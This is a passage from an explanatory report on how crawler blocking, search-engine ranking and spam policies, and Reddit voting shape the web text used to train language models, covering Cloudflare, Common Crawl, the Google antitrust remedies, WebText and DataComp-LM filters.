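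One result suggests that refusals have not lowered the quality of the whole corpus. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti took 10,000 passages from each FineWeb release since 2015 and scored them with the classifier used to build FineWeb-Edu, a subset of FineWeb meant to contain educational text. Passages that scored high enough for FineWeb-Edu made up an average of 8.3% of tokens before 2022 and 9.7% since then.

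The share of educational text rose even though many of its sources had blocked crawlers. More than 20% of the FineWeb-Edu tokens collected before 2024 came from sites that were blocking Common Crawl from those same pages by August 2025. Other sites may have made up for the loss.

The comparison's later period starts in 2022, more than a year before GPTBot arrived, so it could hide a more recent decline. The classifier scores how educational a passage is, so it would not detect the loss of a textbook publisher if similar text from elsewhere replaced that publisher's text.

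### When a network company refuses

Cloudflare runs a content delivery network, so a visitor's request reaches its servers before it reaches the site. Its bot manager can therefore block a crawler that robots.txt allows. According to *Your site, your rules*, a July 2026 company post by Lee and Becker, more than 20% of web domains sit behind Cloudflare.

Until July 2025, AI crawlers could enter a Cloudflare customer's site unless the owner blocked them, according to CJR's *Cloudflare Blocks AI Bots from Scraping Web Content Without Permission* (2025). On 1 July, Cloudflare (2025) announced that it had become the first internet infrastructure provider to block AI crawlers "by default" if they came without permission or payment.

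Cloudflare began asking the owner of every new domain at sign-up whether to allow AI crawlers, according to Khaleej Times' *How AI crawlers scrape the internet at large just changed*. More than a million existing customers had already chosen a one-click block that Cloudflare introduced in September 2024. The company also launched a marketplace where sites can charge crawlers for access, so it has a commercial interest in sites blocking them.

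Cloudflare also offers a robots.txt service. By September 2025, more than 3.8 million domains used it to refuse AI training, according to Cloudflare (2025). The service can add a Content Signal, a line that reads "search=yes,ai-train=no". This line expresses the owner's wishes about how others use the text but does not disallow crawling, so surveys that count only Disallow rules can miss it.

In July 2026 Cloudflare divided AI bots into three main categories: search crawlers, training crawlers and agents, which visit pages on a person's behalf. Lee and Becker announced that from 15 September Cloudflare would block training crawlers and agents from pages with advertisements on new domains unless the owner changed the setting. It would still allow search crawlers.

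Under the plan, Cloudflare would also have applied the strictest relevant rule to crawlers with more than one purpose, so a site that blocked training would also have blocked Googlebot, Microsoft's Bingbot and Apple's Applebot. Many site owners would have had to choose between refusing AI training and appearing in search results.

In August, before the deadline, Cloudflare announced Bot Preference Sync, which writes an owner's Cloudflare settings into robots.txt (Rijo, 2026, *Cloudflare blocks opaque AI crawlers from sites that disallow training*). Cloudflare regularly updates the crawler names in the file, so an owner who has refused the whole training category once will also refuse crawlers that do not exist yet. Sites that carry advertising now disallow training by default.

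Cloudflare's *Have it both ways* (2026), published on 15 September, introduced an "Accountable" designation as part of a shared model with Apple, Google and Microsoft. Under the new system, crawlers that combine search and training can keep their access to sites that disallow training, provided their operators disclose how they use the data. According to Southern (2026), in *Cloudflare Lets Sites Disallow AI Training Without Blocking Googlebot*, Google and Apple honour the training opt-out, while Bing's support was still pending at the time.

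Cloudflare has replaced a planned block with a request for the largest search companies. In *Cloudflare drops planned Googlebot block for sites refusing AI training*, Rijo (2026) reports that Bing plans to honour the request from early 2027. He also reports that fewer than 1% of Cloudflare's sites refuse search crawlers, while 17% block AI training, though some of that 17% may have kept a default setting.

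Smaller crawlers have more difficulty getting access. Cloudflare blocks unverified bots by default, and its options for blocking AI also stop some unverified bots, according to Cloudflare's *Block AI Bots*. A university that builds a new crawler may need Cloudflare's approval to reach a large part of the web. Cloudflare also classifies Common Crawl's CCBot as an AI bot, even though many researchers who do not work on AI use Common Crawl.

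### Refusals that Common Crawl recorded

Common Crawl stores the error pages its crawler receives, so its records contain traces of bot managers. In *Web Crawl Refusals*, Ansar, Sperotto and Holz (2025) searched the records of a crawl from November and December 2023. They wrote 147 text patterns to match refusal messages, such as "you have been blocked", and separated these from ordinary errors.

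About 800,000 sites, or 1.68% of those in the crawl, had explicitly refused CCBot. Around 80% of them refused every request. At the other sites, most blocks ended within an hour.

Most of the refusals came from sites hosted by one group, Newfold Digital. ModSecurity, a firewall program, produced the messages on 70% of the refusing sites, and 92% of those sites belonged to Newfold customers. Newfold's rule against CCBot blocked it from more than half a million sites. If Newfold had hosted the piano tuner's site, Common Crawl could have missed the hammer guide even though the tuner's robots.txt allowed every crawler.

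The conference paper, also called *Web Crawl Refusals* (2025), gives the share as "at least 1.68%". This is a lower bound because the study left out all sites that refused CCBot in robots.txt and counted only explicit refusals, not unanswered requests or vague error messages. Ansar and colleagues also looked only at unsuccessful responses, so they would have missed a refusal that the server labelled as a normal page.

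The data also predates Cloudflare's one-click block and its July 2025 policy change, so the share may be considerably higher now. Nobody has yet published the same measurement for a 2026 crawl.

Servers' responses also make it hard to tell when a crawler should try again. Ansar and colleagues found 31 different status codes, the numbers servers use to report the result of a request. Code 429 means "too many requests", so a crawler that receives it should slow down, but 40% of the sites that used it for refusals never let CCBot in. A crawler that slows down and retries could therefore keep doing so without ever gaining access.

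### Googlebot and the licensees

Site owners who name a crawler in robots.txt are much more likely to ban Common Crawl's CCBot from the whole site than Google's search crawler, Googlebot. *Different annual statistics of the Common Crawl robots.txt web archives* reports that in the most recent year, 98.97% of the files that named CCBot banned it from the whole site, compared with 1.83% for Googlebot. In the earliest year, the shares were 20.43% and 2.86%. These shares are only of files that name each crawler, so they do not mean that nearly every site refuses CCBot.

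Search traffic explains much of the difference, since a site that refuses Googlebot risks losing visitors. Lee and Becker argue that this gives established search companies an unfair advantage if they use one crawler for both search and training. Small sites then have to accept training or risk disappearing from search results.

Google lets publishers opt out of AI training without leaving its search results, but the opt-out is narrow. In May 2025, Eli Collins, a vice president at Google's AI lab, DeepMind, testified in the US government's antitrust case against the company. He said the opt-out covered DeepMind's work, but other parts of Google could still train on the text for their own products, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Can Train Search AI With Web Content After AI Opt-Out* (2025).

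A government lawyer asked whether Google's search division could train DeepMind's Gemini model on text that publishers had withheld. The Decoder's *Google uses publisher content to train AI despite opt-outs* quotes Collins's reply, "Correct — for use in search." The article treats this as evidence that Google was already doing so, but the quoted answer confirms only that it could. Publishers could keep new pages from the search division by blocking Googlebot, but they would lose their place in Google's results.

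The court also saw an internal Google document from summer 2024. Of 160 billion tokens intended for training, Google had removed 80 billion because publishers had opted out. A developer that honours opt-outs can therefore lose half of a particular collection, though not necessarily half of all its training text. The 160 billion tokens would be only about 1% of a corpus of 15 trillion.

Some news outlets admit crawlers only from companies that have paid them. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that the *Wall Street Journal*, the *New York Post*, *The Times*, *Bild*, the *Washington Post* and *Le Monde* allowed OpenAI's crawlers but refused others, and the researchers attribute this to licensing agreements. OpenAI can therefore collect articles that Common Crawl cannot, so researchers who study open corpora may overestimate how much of this journalism is missing from OpenAI's training data.

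### Text that crawlers already have

A new line in robots.txt affects only future visits, but Common Crawl's archives go back many years. Most developers who check robots.txt at all do so only at the time of crawling. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes how the developers of the Swiss model of that name also applied recent refusals to text crawled earlier.

The team ranked websites by how much text they contributed to FineWeb and its multilingual counterpart, FineWeb-2, and took the top million sites in English and the top million in other languages. It then downloaded the robots.txt files still available in January 2025. If a site refused at least one crawler on a list that included GPTBot, CCBot and ClaudeBot, the team removed the site's blocked content from every crawl between 2013 and 2024.

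| Corpus | Tokens before | Tokens after | Approximate loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu (English) | 4.9 trillion | 4.5 trillion | 8% |
| FineWeb-2 (multilingual) | 47 trillion | 45 trillion | 4% |

The team used the refusals themselves to decide which documents to remove, and it interpreted them broadly. By its count, about 82% of the removed English documents came from sites that refused GPTBot and 64% from sites that refused CCBot. More than a third therefore came from sites that had not refused CCBot, the crawler that collected them.

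The filter was otherwise lenient. The team kept text if it could not find a robots.txt file, and it did not check sites outside the two top-million lists. In the multilingual corpus, the filter mainly reduced text in European languages that had plenty of it.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that over 20% of older FineWeb-Edu tokens came from sites that now refuse CCBot, compared with the 8% loss for Apertus. But they checked robots.txt seven months later and sampled only from the million most visited sites, which refuse more often than others. The Apertus figure is therefore a better estimate of what a developer would have lost from the whole corpus in early 2025. Neither figure measures how such losses affect a model's performance.

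Publishers can also ask Common Crawl to remove articles it has already collected. Common Crawl says it cannot edit its archive files after publication without damaging them, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. Instead, it leaves the addresses out of later crawls and hides them from its public search tools. A publisher that searches for its articles may find none, although they are still in the files that developers download.

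The *New York Times* asked Common Crawl to remove its articles in July 2023, and a *Times* spokesperson said in November that Common Crawl had complied. Two years later, an investigation by *The Atlantic* found many *Times* articles still in the archives. The Danish Rights Alliance, which represents publishers and other rights holders, made a similar request in July 2024. In December, Common Crawl's lawyer wrote that "approximately 50% of this content has been removed". Other publishers were told that removal was 50%, 70% and then 80% complete.

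Common Crawl denies misleading anyone and says it has always described removal as slow and incomplete. But its storage records show no changes to the content files since 2016, so the percentages cannot refer to deletions from those files. Its director, Rich Skrenta, did not answer when *The Atlantic* asked where the percentages came from.

Since September 2025, Common Crawl (2025) has published a list of all the legal opt-out requests it has received, because many users of its data did not know about the requests. Developers who download older crawls can use the list to find and remove the affected text themselves.

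## Search ranking and search spam rules

Many sites refuse AI crawlers but still allow search crawlers, so search companies can collect pages that most AI developers cannot. Search companies have also scored those pages for quality, popularity and spam, and some developers have applied these judgements directly to training text. Search ranking may also affect training text indirectly, by changing which pages people read and link to, but there is less evidence for this.

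### A corpus from Bing's index

Common Crawl once used a list donated by Blekko to decide which pages to fetch. A more recent and better-documented example of direct use is ClueWeb22, a collection of 10 billion pages from the index of Microsoft's search engine, Bing. *ClueWeb22* (Overwijk, Xiong and colleagues, 2022) explains how the pages were chosen.

Microsoft already had a model that predicted how likely a page was to receive a "satisfied" click, meaning one that met a searcher's need. It was trained on Bing users' past clicks, and its inputs included a page's links, domain, text and structure. It gave each page a single score for all searches combined. The team used this score to divide the pages Bing had discovered into four groups.

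| Group | Pages in it | Pages sampled |
|---|---|---|
| Super head | The most popular pages, such as Wikipedia articles and large news sites | 200 million |
| Head | Other regularly visited pages, where most search traffic lands | 1.8 billion |
| Tail | Pages that people with specific needs still visit | 8 billion |
| Super tail | Most of the pages the crawler found, which hardly anyone visits | None |

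The full collection holds 16.7 trillion tokens. Pages from the super head average about 3,500 tokens and pages from the tail about 1,300, so the popular groups make up a larger share of the text than of the pages.

Before sampling, the team applied standard spam and adult filters and excluded some sites that mainly contained personal information. It left out the super tail because the pages it inspected there were poor, and including enough of them to capture the useful ones would have made the collection too expensive to distribute. Most of the pages Bing knew about therefore could not be selected. If only a handful of people a year reached the piano tuner's hammer guide through Bing, the guide would probably have been left out, however good its advice.

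The scores look sensible for searchers. Among examples from English Wikipedia, an article on the Chevrolet Corvette is in the top group, a list of events in film in 1897 is in the next, and an editors' discussion page is in the tail. A language model might still learn something from the discussion page, where people argue about what an article should contain. Clicks measure which pages searchers want to open, and those aren't necessarily the most useful pages for training a model.

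About 40% of ClueWeb22's pages are in English, compared with 46.6% of Common Crawl's in the same year. A search engine's selection can contain a smaller share of English pages than one based on links, but the two collections differ in too many ways to show what causes the gap.

ClueWeb22 is available for research, so it has probably had little direct effect on commercial models, but it does affect research on how to choose training data. Yu, Liu and Xiong tested Craw4LLM, their alternative to ranking pages by links, in a simulated crawl of 900 million ClueWeb22 pages. Their crawler could find only pages that had already passed Bing's filters and popularity test.

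### SafeSearch as a training filter

Search companies can also use their private tools on their own training data. Overwijk and colleagues cite corpora at Google and DeepMind and suggest that such corpora may exist only at companies with a search business. One of these is MassiveText, which DeepMind built for Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters.

*Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021) describes how DeepMind filtered the training data for Gopher. MassiveWeb, the web portion of the MassiveText dataset, supplied 48% of the training text. DeepMind removed pages from it that failed SafeSearch, Google's filter for explicit search results. The team chose SafeSearch over a list of forbidden words because earlier research had found that such lists removed a disproportionate amount of harmless text connected with minority groups.

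This choice may have avoided some crude mistakes, but it made the filter harder to check. Outsiders cannot rerun it as they could a published word list, because Google keeps the classifier private and DeepMind did not publish the corpus. If SafeSearch wrongly marked a sexual health clinic's page as explicit, the same error could hide the page from searchers and remove it from the training data.

### How Google decides what to crawl

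Much of the public evidence about Google's crawler comes from the US government's antitrust case, in which a federal court ruled in 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. In the remedies decision, *United States v. Google LLC* (2025), Judge Amit Mehta found that Google uses data about its users at every stage of search, including crawling. Quality and popularity signals help Google decide how often to revisit a page.

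Elizabeth Reid, the head of Google Search, described how Google builds its index in an affidavit quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Monopoly Appeal Legal Docs Mention Search Signals* (2026). Google first uses quality and freshness signals to direct its crawler towards pages that are likely to help searchers. It then labels the crawled pages, marking spam and duplicates, and builds the index from only a fraction of them. It sorts the index into tiers by how often it expects to need a page and how fresh the page has to be.

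Whether spam scores affect crawling is less clear. Marie Haynes, a search consultant quoted by Search Engine Roundtable, reads Mehta's opinion as evidence that a high spam score can stop Google from crawling a page. According to Reid, Google marks pages as spam after crawling them. Both could be right, since a spam label from one crawl could affect whether Google crawls the page again.

Google can learn from clicks that people value a page even if few sites link to it. Common Crawl has no click data and relies on links. A local bus timetable that thousands of people open but nobody links to could therefore do well in Google's crawl and badly in Common Crawl's. However, a page has to appear in search results before searchers can click on it, so Google's signals also favour pages it already shows.

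These choices could affect Google's AI models, because its crawlers gather material for both search and training. Mehta found that Google does not use records of searches and clicks to pretrain its base Gemini models. The company had considered doing so and decided the benefits did not justify the cost. His finding does not settle whether Google uses page scores derived from those records to choose training pages.

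### The index data Google must share

Mehta also ordered Google to give some of its index data to competitors. The government had asked for regular updates, but he limited the order to a one-time snapshot for each company, taken around the time it qualifies. The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025), dated 5 December, lists the data Google must share for each page in its web index. An AI developer could use most of this data to build a corpus.

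| Data Google must provide | Possible use in building a corpus |
|---|---|
| An identifier for each page and a note of its duplicates | Removing copies |
| The page's web address | Finding pages to crawl |
| When Google first saw the address | Estimating the page's age |
| When Google last crawled it | Getting a rough idea of how often Google visits |
| Spam score | Filtering |
| Device type | Choosing between mobile and desktop versions |

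The list contains no page text and no quality or popularity scores. A competitor would have to crawl the pages itself, and many sites that allow Google's crawler might block the competitor's. Google must separately share some of the search and click data behind two of its ranking systems, but not the user data it uses to train its AI models.

The addresses could still be valuable. Witnesses told the court that a new search engine can fairly quickly build an index that answers 80% of queries, but that the other 20% require obscure pages that are hard to find. Common Crawl also has trouble finding sites that few others link to. A developer with Google's list could crawl these pages directly instead of relying on links to find them.

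AI companies can qualify because the judgment defines a competitor as any company that offers, or may soon offer, a general search engine, search text advertising or a generative AI product in the United States. Answering questions on a wide range of topics must be one of the AI product's main functions. To qualify, the company must also meet security standards, pose no risk to national security, and show that it plans to invest and compete in or with the markets for search or search advertising. In the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), published with the judgment, Mehta names OpenAI among the companies that should have no trouble renewing their status each year.

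A laboratory that only trains models might not qualify, and Common Crawl probably wouldn't either. Even a company that qualifies is not allowed to share or sell the data without permission, so it could not publish Google's spam scores in an open corpus.

Under the judgment, companies must use the index data for "the exclusive purpose of serving users" through a search engine, search advertising or an AI product. The judgment does not say whether this permits AI training. In the accompanying opinion, Mehta explains that companies may use the data to improve algorithms and products if they are developing something that can compete in these markets. That could include using Google's spam scores to filter a chatbot's training text.

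The judgment also requires Google to supply qualified competitors with search results for some of their users' queries. Mehta agreed with Google that competitors should not train language models on these results, but he did not set the same limit for the index data. Whether they can train on the index data may depend on the licence. The government and a technical committee had to submit a template for it within six months of the judgment taking effect in February 2026.

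Google objects most strongly to sharing the spam scores. Reid argued that "fighting spam depends on obscurity", because spammers who obtained leaked scores could buy or hack the sites that Google trusted most. The argument is plausible, and it also applies to any secret filter that developers use on training data. Publishing the filter's scores would let outsiders check it for errors but would also help people evade it.

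Google appealed and in January 2026 asked the court to suspend the data-sharing requirements (MLex, *Google seeks partial stay of judgment in US DOJ's search monopoly lawsuit*, 2026). Mehta refused in May because the sharing was still months away (MLex, *Google denied move to stay judgment in US DOJ search monopoly suit*, 2026). He ordered the government to give 45 days' notice before any competitor receives access, so that Google can ask again for a suspension.

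Both sides have appealed. The government wants the appeals court to uphold the monopoly finding but stop Google from sharing advertising revenue with companies such as Apple (MediaPost, *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court*, 2026). In October, Google asked the court to reverse the finding (MediaPost, *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict*, 2026). If Google succeeds, the data-sharing order will lose its legal basis. The two sides have jointly asked for a hearing as soon as 9 December (Law360, *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*).

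### From search ranking to links and back

Search engines may also influence corpora built without search data. A page that ranks highly gets more readers, and some of them link to it. Those links can raise the site's harmonic centrality, which leads Common Crawl to fetch more of its pages. Search engines also use links to rank pages, so the new links can bring the page still more readers and links.

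Cho and Roy (2004) tested part of this argument in *Impact of Search Engines on Page Popularity*. They tracked links to pages on 154 websites for seven months. The 20% of pages that had the most links at the start gained about 70% of the new ones, while the bottom 60% gained almost none.

They then used a mathematical model to estimate how search affects new pages. If people find pages only by following links, the model makes visits proportional to a page's popularity, P. If people use only a search engine that ranks pages by popularity, two effects combine:

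visits ∝ rank^(−3/2) and rank ∝ P^(−3/2), so visits ∝ P^(9/4)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and rank 1 is the top result. If one page is a tenth as popular as another, it gets a tenth as many visits in the link-following model, but only about 1/178 as many in the search model. In Cho and Roy's calculations, a new page took roughly 60 times as long to become popular when people relied on search.

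Fortunato, Flammini and colleagues (2006) came to the opposite conclusion in *Topical Interests and the Mitigation of Search Engine Bias*. They compared websites' traffic with their number of incoming links. If people relied only on a search engine that favoured popular sites, traffic should have been proportional to links^1.8. If they only followed links, it should have been proportional to the number of links. The observed traffic was closer to links^0.8, so popular sites received less traffic than they would have in either case.

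Fortunato and colleagues attribute this to the variety of things people search for. Someone who types "replace broken piano hammer" sees the most popular of the few pages that match. The tuner's page can come first because the largest sites have nothing on the subject. Cho and Roy's model has one ranking for everyone, so it leaves out this advantage.

The traffic data make the second account more convincing for ordinary, specific searches, but they do not isolate the effect of search engines, because people also reach sites through links, bookmarks and advertisements. Both studies are about twenty years old, and Google now shows AI-written summaries above some results. Readers who stop at the summary are unlikely to link to pages they have not opened.

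An invented example shows how much the relationship between links and visits matters. One site starts with 80 links and another with 20. In each round, readers add 100 new links, split between the two sites in proportion to their visits. The table gives the results after three rounds.

| Visits proportional to | Links to larger site | Links to smaller site | Smaller site's share |
|---|---|---|---|
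| links^1.8 | 367 | 33 | 8% |
| links | 320 | 80 | 20% |
| links^0.8 | 300 | 100 | 25% |

If a crawler divided its visits according to links, the smaller site's share of the crawl would fall from 20% to 8% in the first case and rise to 25% in the last. The same loop can therefore widen or narrow the gap between the sites.

Common Crawl's ranking makes the real loop weaker than this for sites that already have good links. The shop in the earlier example scored about 12.5 million because 50 million sites could reach it in four steps. If new links shorten all of those routes to three steps, the score rises by only a third, to 16.7 million, no matter how many links it took. The first link from a central site raises the score much more than later ones. Search is therefore most likely to matter for sites that no central site has linked to yet.

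The evidence for each step in the chain differs:

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Higher ranking brings readers | Researchers have measured how clicks fall with rank |
| Readers create links | Cho and Roy counted new links, but not how the people who made them had found the pages |
| Links raise centrality | This follows from the formula if a link creates or shortens a route |
| Centrality brings crawling | Common Crawl documents its page scores and limits for each domain |

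The second step is the weakest because popular pages would attract links even without search engines, so the count of new links cannot show how many search caused. A search company could test this by randomly changing the rank of some pages for a while and counting the links they gain afterwards. Neither study did this or tracked whether pages were later included in a crawl.

### Google's spam rules and publishers

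A search engine can cut a page off from readers by demoting it as spam. In March 2024 Google announced new spam policies, including rules against scaled content abuse and site reputation abuse.

Scaled content abuse means publishing many pages mainly to manipulate search rankings, with little benefit to readers. Examples include stitching together text copied from other sites and generating many pages with AI without adding anything useful. Google's rule applies whether people or software wrote the pages, so AI authorship alone does not make a page spam.

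Site reputation abuse means publishing another company's material on an established site to take advantage of that site's ranking. In one of Google's examples, an educational website hosts reviews of payday loans by an outside company. Google began enforcing its rule against this practice in May 2024. In November it clarified that a site could break the rule even if its own staff were closely involved in producing the material. Some material written by outsiders, such as news agency stories and forum posts, is normally acceptable.

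Google may lower the ranking of pages or whole sites that break its spam rules, or remove them from its results. It finds some violations automatically and others through human reviewers. In April 2024 it reported that its changes had reduced low-quality, unoriginal content in search results by 45%, but Google measured this itself, using its own definition of quality.

Neither rule removes a page from the web. Common Crawl does not use Google's results, so it can still collect a page that Google has demoted, and a developer who wants to exclude the page needs a separate filter. Demotion affects the corpus only if it changes what people do, for example if readers stop linking to the page, or the owner deletes it or stops paying for similar ones. Having fewer loan reviews written to attract search traffic could improve the training data, but if the publisher used the income from them to pay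 reporters, there could also be less journalism.

On 13 November 2025 the European Commission opened a formal investigation into Google's site reputation rule under the Digital Markets Act, which sets rules for the largest online platforms. The Commission's monitoring had indicated that Google was demoting news and other publishers' websites when they included content from commercial partners. The Commission considered hosting such content a common and legitimate way for publishers to earn money. It is examining whether Google treats publishers fairly and without discrimination, and it aimed to conclude within twelve months. If it finds a violation, it can fine Google up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

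Google called the investigation misguided and pointed out that a German court had dismissed a similar complaint. It argues that without the rule, companies could pay respected sites to host poor material and push better pages down the results. This argument has some merit, because a publisher's reputation for news is little evidence of the quality of a loan review from an outside company. But a publisher can lose search traffic even when the partner's material is useful, and Google decides what breaks the rule.

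## Votes, moderation and spam removal on platforms

Platforms rank and remove text to keep their sites useful to members. On Reddit, a site made up of thousands of discussion forums, members vote posts and comments up or down, and volunteer moderators delete those that break a forum's rules. AI developers have used the votes directly, to pick web pages for training and to train software to recognize good text. Deletions mostly affect training data indirectly, because a crawler cannot collect a post that moderators have already deleted.

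### From Reddit votes to WebText

Reddit calls the score of a post or comment its karma. Karma is roughly upvotes minus downvotes, and items with more karma appear higher on the page, according to *Talking to the crowd* (2015), a study of what Reddit users respond to.

In 2019 OpenAI used Reddit karma to build WebText, the corpus for GPT-2. It collected pages linked from Reddit posts with at least three karma. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) treated the score as a sign that other people had found a link "interesting, educational, or just funny". This gave OpenAI about 8 million pages without anyone there having to read them first. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) notes that the corpus excluded Wikipedia.

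A new post starts with one point from its author, so a link needed only two more upvotes than downvotes to qualify for WebText. The piano tuner's hammer guide could have entered the dataset if someone had posted it in a forum for piano owners and two members had upvoted it, but an equally good guide that nobody posted could not. Voters were deciding what other members of their forum should see, and in 2016 few could have guessed that they were also choosing text for a language model.

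### How the votes reached GPT-3

OpenAI used Reddit votes to select some of GPT-3's training data. It trained the model on WebText2, a larger version of WebText with links collected over a longer period, and gave this source far more weight than its size would suggest. The shares below follow from the token counts in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*.

| Source | Share of available tokens | Share of training mix | Weight relative to size |
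|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, filtered | 82.2% | 60% | 0.7 |
| WebText2 | 3.8% | 22% | 5.8 |
| Books1 | 2.4% | 8% | 3.3 |
| Books2 | 11.0% | 8% | 0.7 |
| Wikipedia | 0.6% | 3% | 5.0 |

By these figures, a token from WebText2 counted about 7.9 times as much as one from Common Crawl. The paper also reports that the model made 2.9 passes over WebText2, 6.6 times as many as over Common Crawl. The two ratios should match. Since 22% of the 300 billion training tokens would mean about 3.5 passes over WebText2, one of the published numbers must be slightly off. Either way, the Reddit source received several times the weight it would have had in proportion to its size.

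OpenAI also used WebText to filter Common Crawl. It trained a classifier to tell reference text (WebText, Wikipedia and a collection of books) from raw Common Crawl pages. The classifier then gave every Common Crawl document a score between 0 and 1, with high scores for documents that resembled the reference text. OpenAI kept a document if a random number was larger than 1 minus its score. The random numbers came from a Pareto distribution, which mostly produces small values and occasionally a large one. The chance of keeping a document works out as:

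P(kept) = (2 − score)^(−α)

A higher α makes the filter stricter. OpenAI set it to 9, while EleutherAI later used 3 for Pile-CC, its filtered version of Common Crawl.

| Classifier score | Chance of being kept, GPT-3 (α = 9) | Chance of being kept, Pile-CC (α = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.9 | 42% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% | 30% |
| 0 | 0.2% | 12.5% |

The random element let in some documents that looked nothing like the reference text. OpenAI chose the value 9 to match the classifier's scores for WebText itself, so the Reddit corpus influenced both the filter's strictness and its standard of quality.

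This second use gave the votes much wider influence than the first. WebText could contain only pages that someone had posted on Reddit, but the classifier could score any page. The classifier also learned the style of its examples, along with whatever quality they had. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) rebuilt it and found that the rebuilt version favoured school newspapers from wealthier areas. Votes therefore influenced both the 22% of the training mix that came from WebText2 and, together with Wikipedia and books, the 60% that came from Common Crawl. The GPT-3 paper thanks the people "involved in indexing or upvoting the content".

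### Open copies of WebText

OpenAI did not publish WebText, so other developers rebuilt it. *AboutMe* (2024), a study of how quality filters treat different kinds of website, reports that EleutherAI used one of these copies, OpenWebText2, in the filter for its corpus, the Pile. OpenWebText2 contains pages that Reddit users had shared and upvoted at least three times by April 2020.

EleutherAI relied on Reddit more heavily than OpenAI had. It tested one classifier that used the whole Pile as reference text, including books and scientific papers, and another that used only OpenWebText2, a collection of pages linked from Reddit. The scores differed little, according to *The Pile* (2021), so the team used OpenWebText2 alone. This made pages linked from Reddit the only examples of good writing used to filter Pile-CC, a widely reused dataset.

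EleutherAI set the filter's strictness according to how much text it needed. It chose an α that kept about 24% of documents, while OpenAI's setting would have kept 6%. A page with a middling score could therefore be in Pile-CC just because EleutherAI needed the text.

A stricter filter would not necessarily have produced a better model. *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (2021) tested six levels of strictness (α from 1 to 8) using a classifier trained on OpenWebText2. For each level, it built a 40-gigabyte training set and trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters. Because the sets were the same size, stricter filters needed more raw text to fill them. Very strict filtering made the models worse on many tasks, probably because resemblance to pages popular on Reddit is only a proxy for quality, and a stricter filter increasingly selects for resemblance rather than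 quality. Baack cites the same concern about documents that satisfy a classifier through superficial features.

### What a vote measures

Baack also objects to relying on Reddit votes. He argues that Reddit's users are a fairly uniform group and that some of its forums are toxic, so OpenWebText2 probably includes pages that toxic communities liked, though he does not estimate how many.

Votes are a weak guide even to what Reddit users like. *GuessTheKarma* (2018) tested this with an online game that showed players pairs of Reddit images without their scores and asked which they preferred. Most players preferred the higher-scoring image in only 68% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The figure rose to nearly 90% when one image had a low score and the other was among the highest-scoring in its forum.

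The WebText rule set its cutoff at three karma, where scores are least informative, because one user's vote could lift a link from two points to three. A score of 30,000 probably means that many people liked a link, but the rule treated that link the same as one with a score of 3.

Few people cast these early votes. In a survey of people who played a game about Reddit, 63.4% of respondents said they voted on posts, but only 12.9% said they voted in the section for new posts, where a link usually gets its first points. The respondents had chosen to play the game, so they may not be typical Reddit users. *She's Reddit* (2018) cites evidence that people upvote contributions without reading them and concludes that votes are not a reliable measure of quality.

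Three points may still have been a useful threshold, because most posts and comments on Reddit get almost no attention. *Talking to the crowd* found that slightly more than half of all comments had exactly one point, meaning only the author had voted. If link posts follow a similar pattern, the rule removed most of them, along with much of the spam. It would have been better at excluding junk than at finding the best pages.

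### Classifiers trained on forum answers

*DataComp-LM* (2024) describes a later project that compared many ways of filtering the same pool of Common Crawl text. The team trained its preferred classifier partly on answers that Reddit users had written, rather than on pages they had linked to. The answers came from Explain Like I'm Five, a forum where people ask for simple explanations, and the team took the one with the most karma for each question.

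The other examples of good text came from OpenHermes 2.5, a set of instructions and responses written mostly by AI models. For examples of ordinary text, the team used random web pages. It then scored the whole pool with the finished classifier, kept the top 10% and discarded the rest. The GPT-3 rule, by contrast, gave even the lowest-scoring document about a 1 in 500 chance of being kept.

This mixture worked better than reference text from Wikipedia or OpenWebText2. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) points out that the mixture consists mainly of questions, instructions and answers instead of encyclopedia articles or book chapters. If the piano tuner published a page that asks why a hammer sticks and then explains it, that page would probably score higher than a bare table of part numbers. Language model tests also consist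 largely of questions, which may partly explain why this style does well on them.

| Corpus | How Reddit votes affect it |
|---|---|
| WebText (2019) | Contains pages linked in posts with at least three karma |
| GPT-3's training mix (2020) | Includes WebText2, and uses WebText as one of several references for filtering Common Crawl |
| Pile-CC (2021) | Uses pages with Reddit upvotes as the only reference for filtering |
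| DataComp-LM's filtered corpus (2024) | Uses the top-voted answers from one forum as part of the reference |

The classifier is very simple and uses the words and pairs of neighbouring words in a document. Adding the pairs raised two of the three test scores by about a point and slightly lowered the third. The classifier can detect the vocabulary of a patient explanation but cannot check whether the explanation is correct, whereas a voter on the forum might have known that an answer was wrong.

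*Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) trained a classifier on the same two sources and looked at the documents with the most surprising scores. The classifier gave its top-ranked document a 100% probability of being good text. That document was a short item about the fashion label Pyer Moss setting aside $10,000 for medical supplies. It is harmless, but few people would call it a good example of an explanation. The paper promotes a rival filtering method and chose its examples because they were odd, so they don't show how often the classifier is wrong.

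Developers continue to reuse the recipe. *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025) tried two classifiers as the last stage of a new pipeline, one trained on OpenHermes and Explain Like I'm Five and one that took its good examples from the highest-scoring part of the team's own data. *Olmo 3* borrowed other parts of DataComp-LM's pipeline, including its rules on length and repetition, which do not depend on votes. "Uses DataComp-LM's filters" can therefore refer to the classifier or to these other rules, and only the classifier passes on the preferences of a Reddit forum.

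### Deleted posts and the timing of a crawl

A post has to pass moderation before anyone can vote on it. Reddit's own spam filters catch some posts as they arrive. Many forums also use AutoModerator, a program that applies rules written by the forum's moderators, such as holding back posts from new accounts. Human moderators handle much of the rest, often after a member complains.

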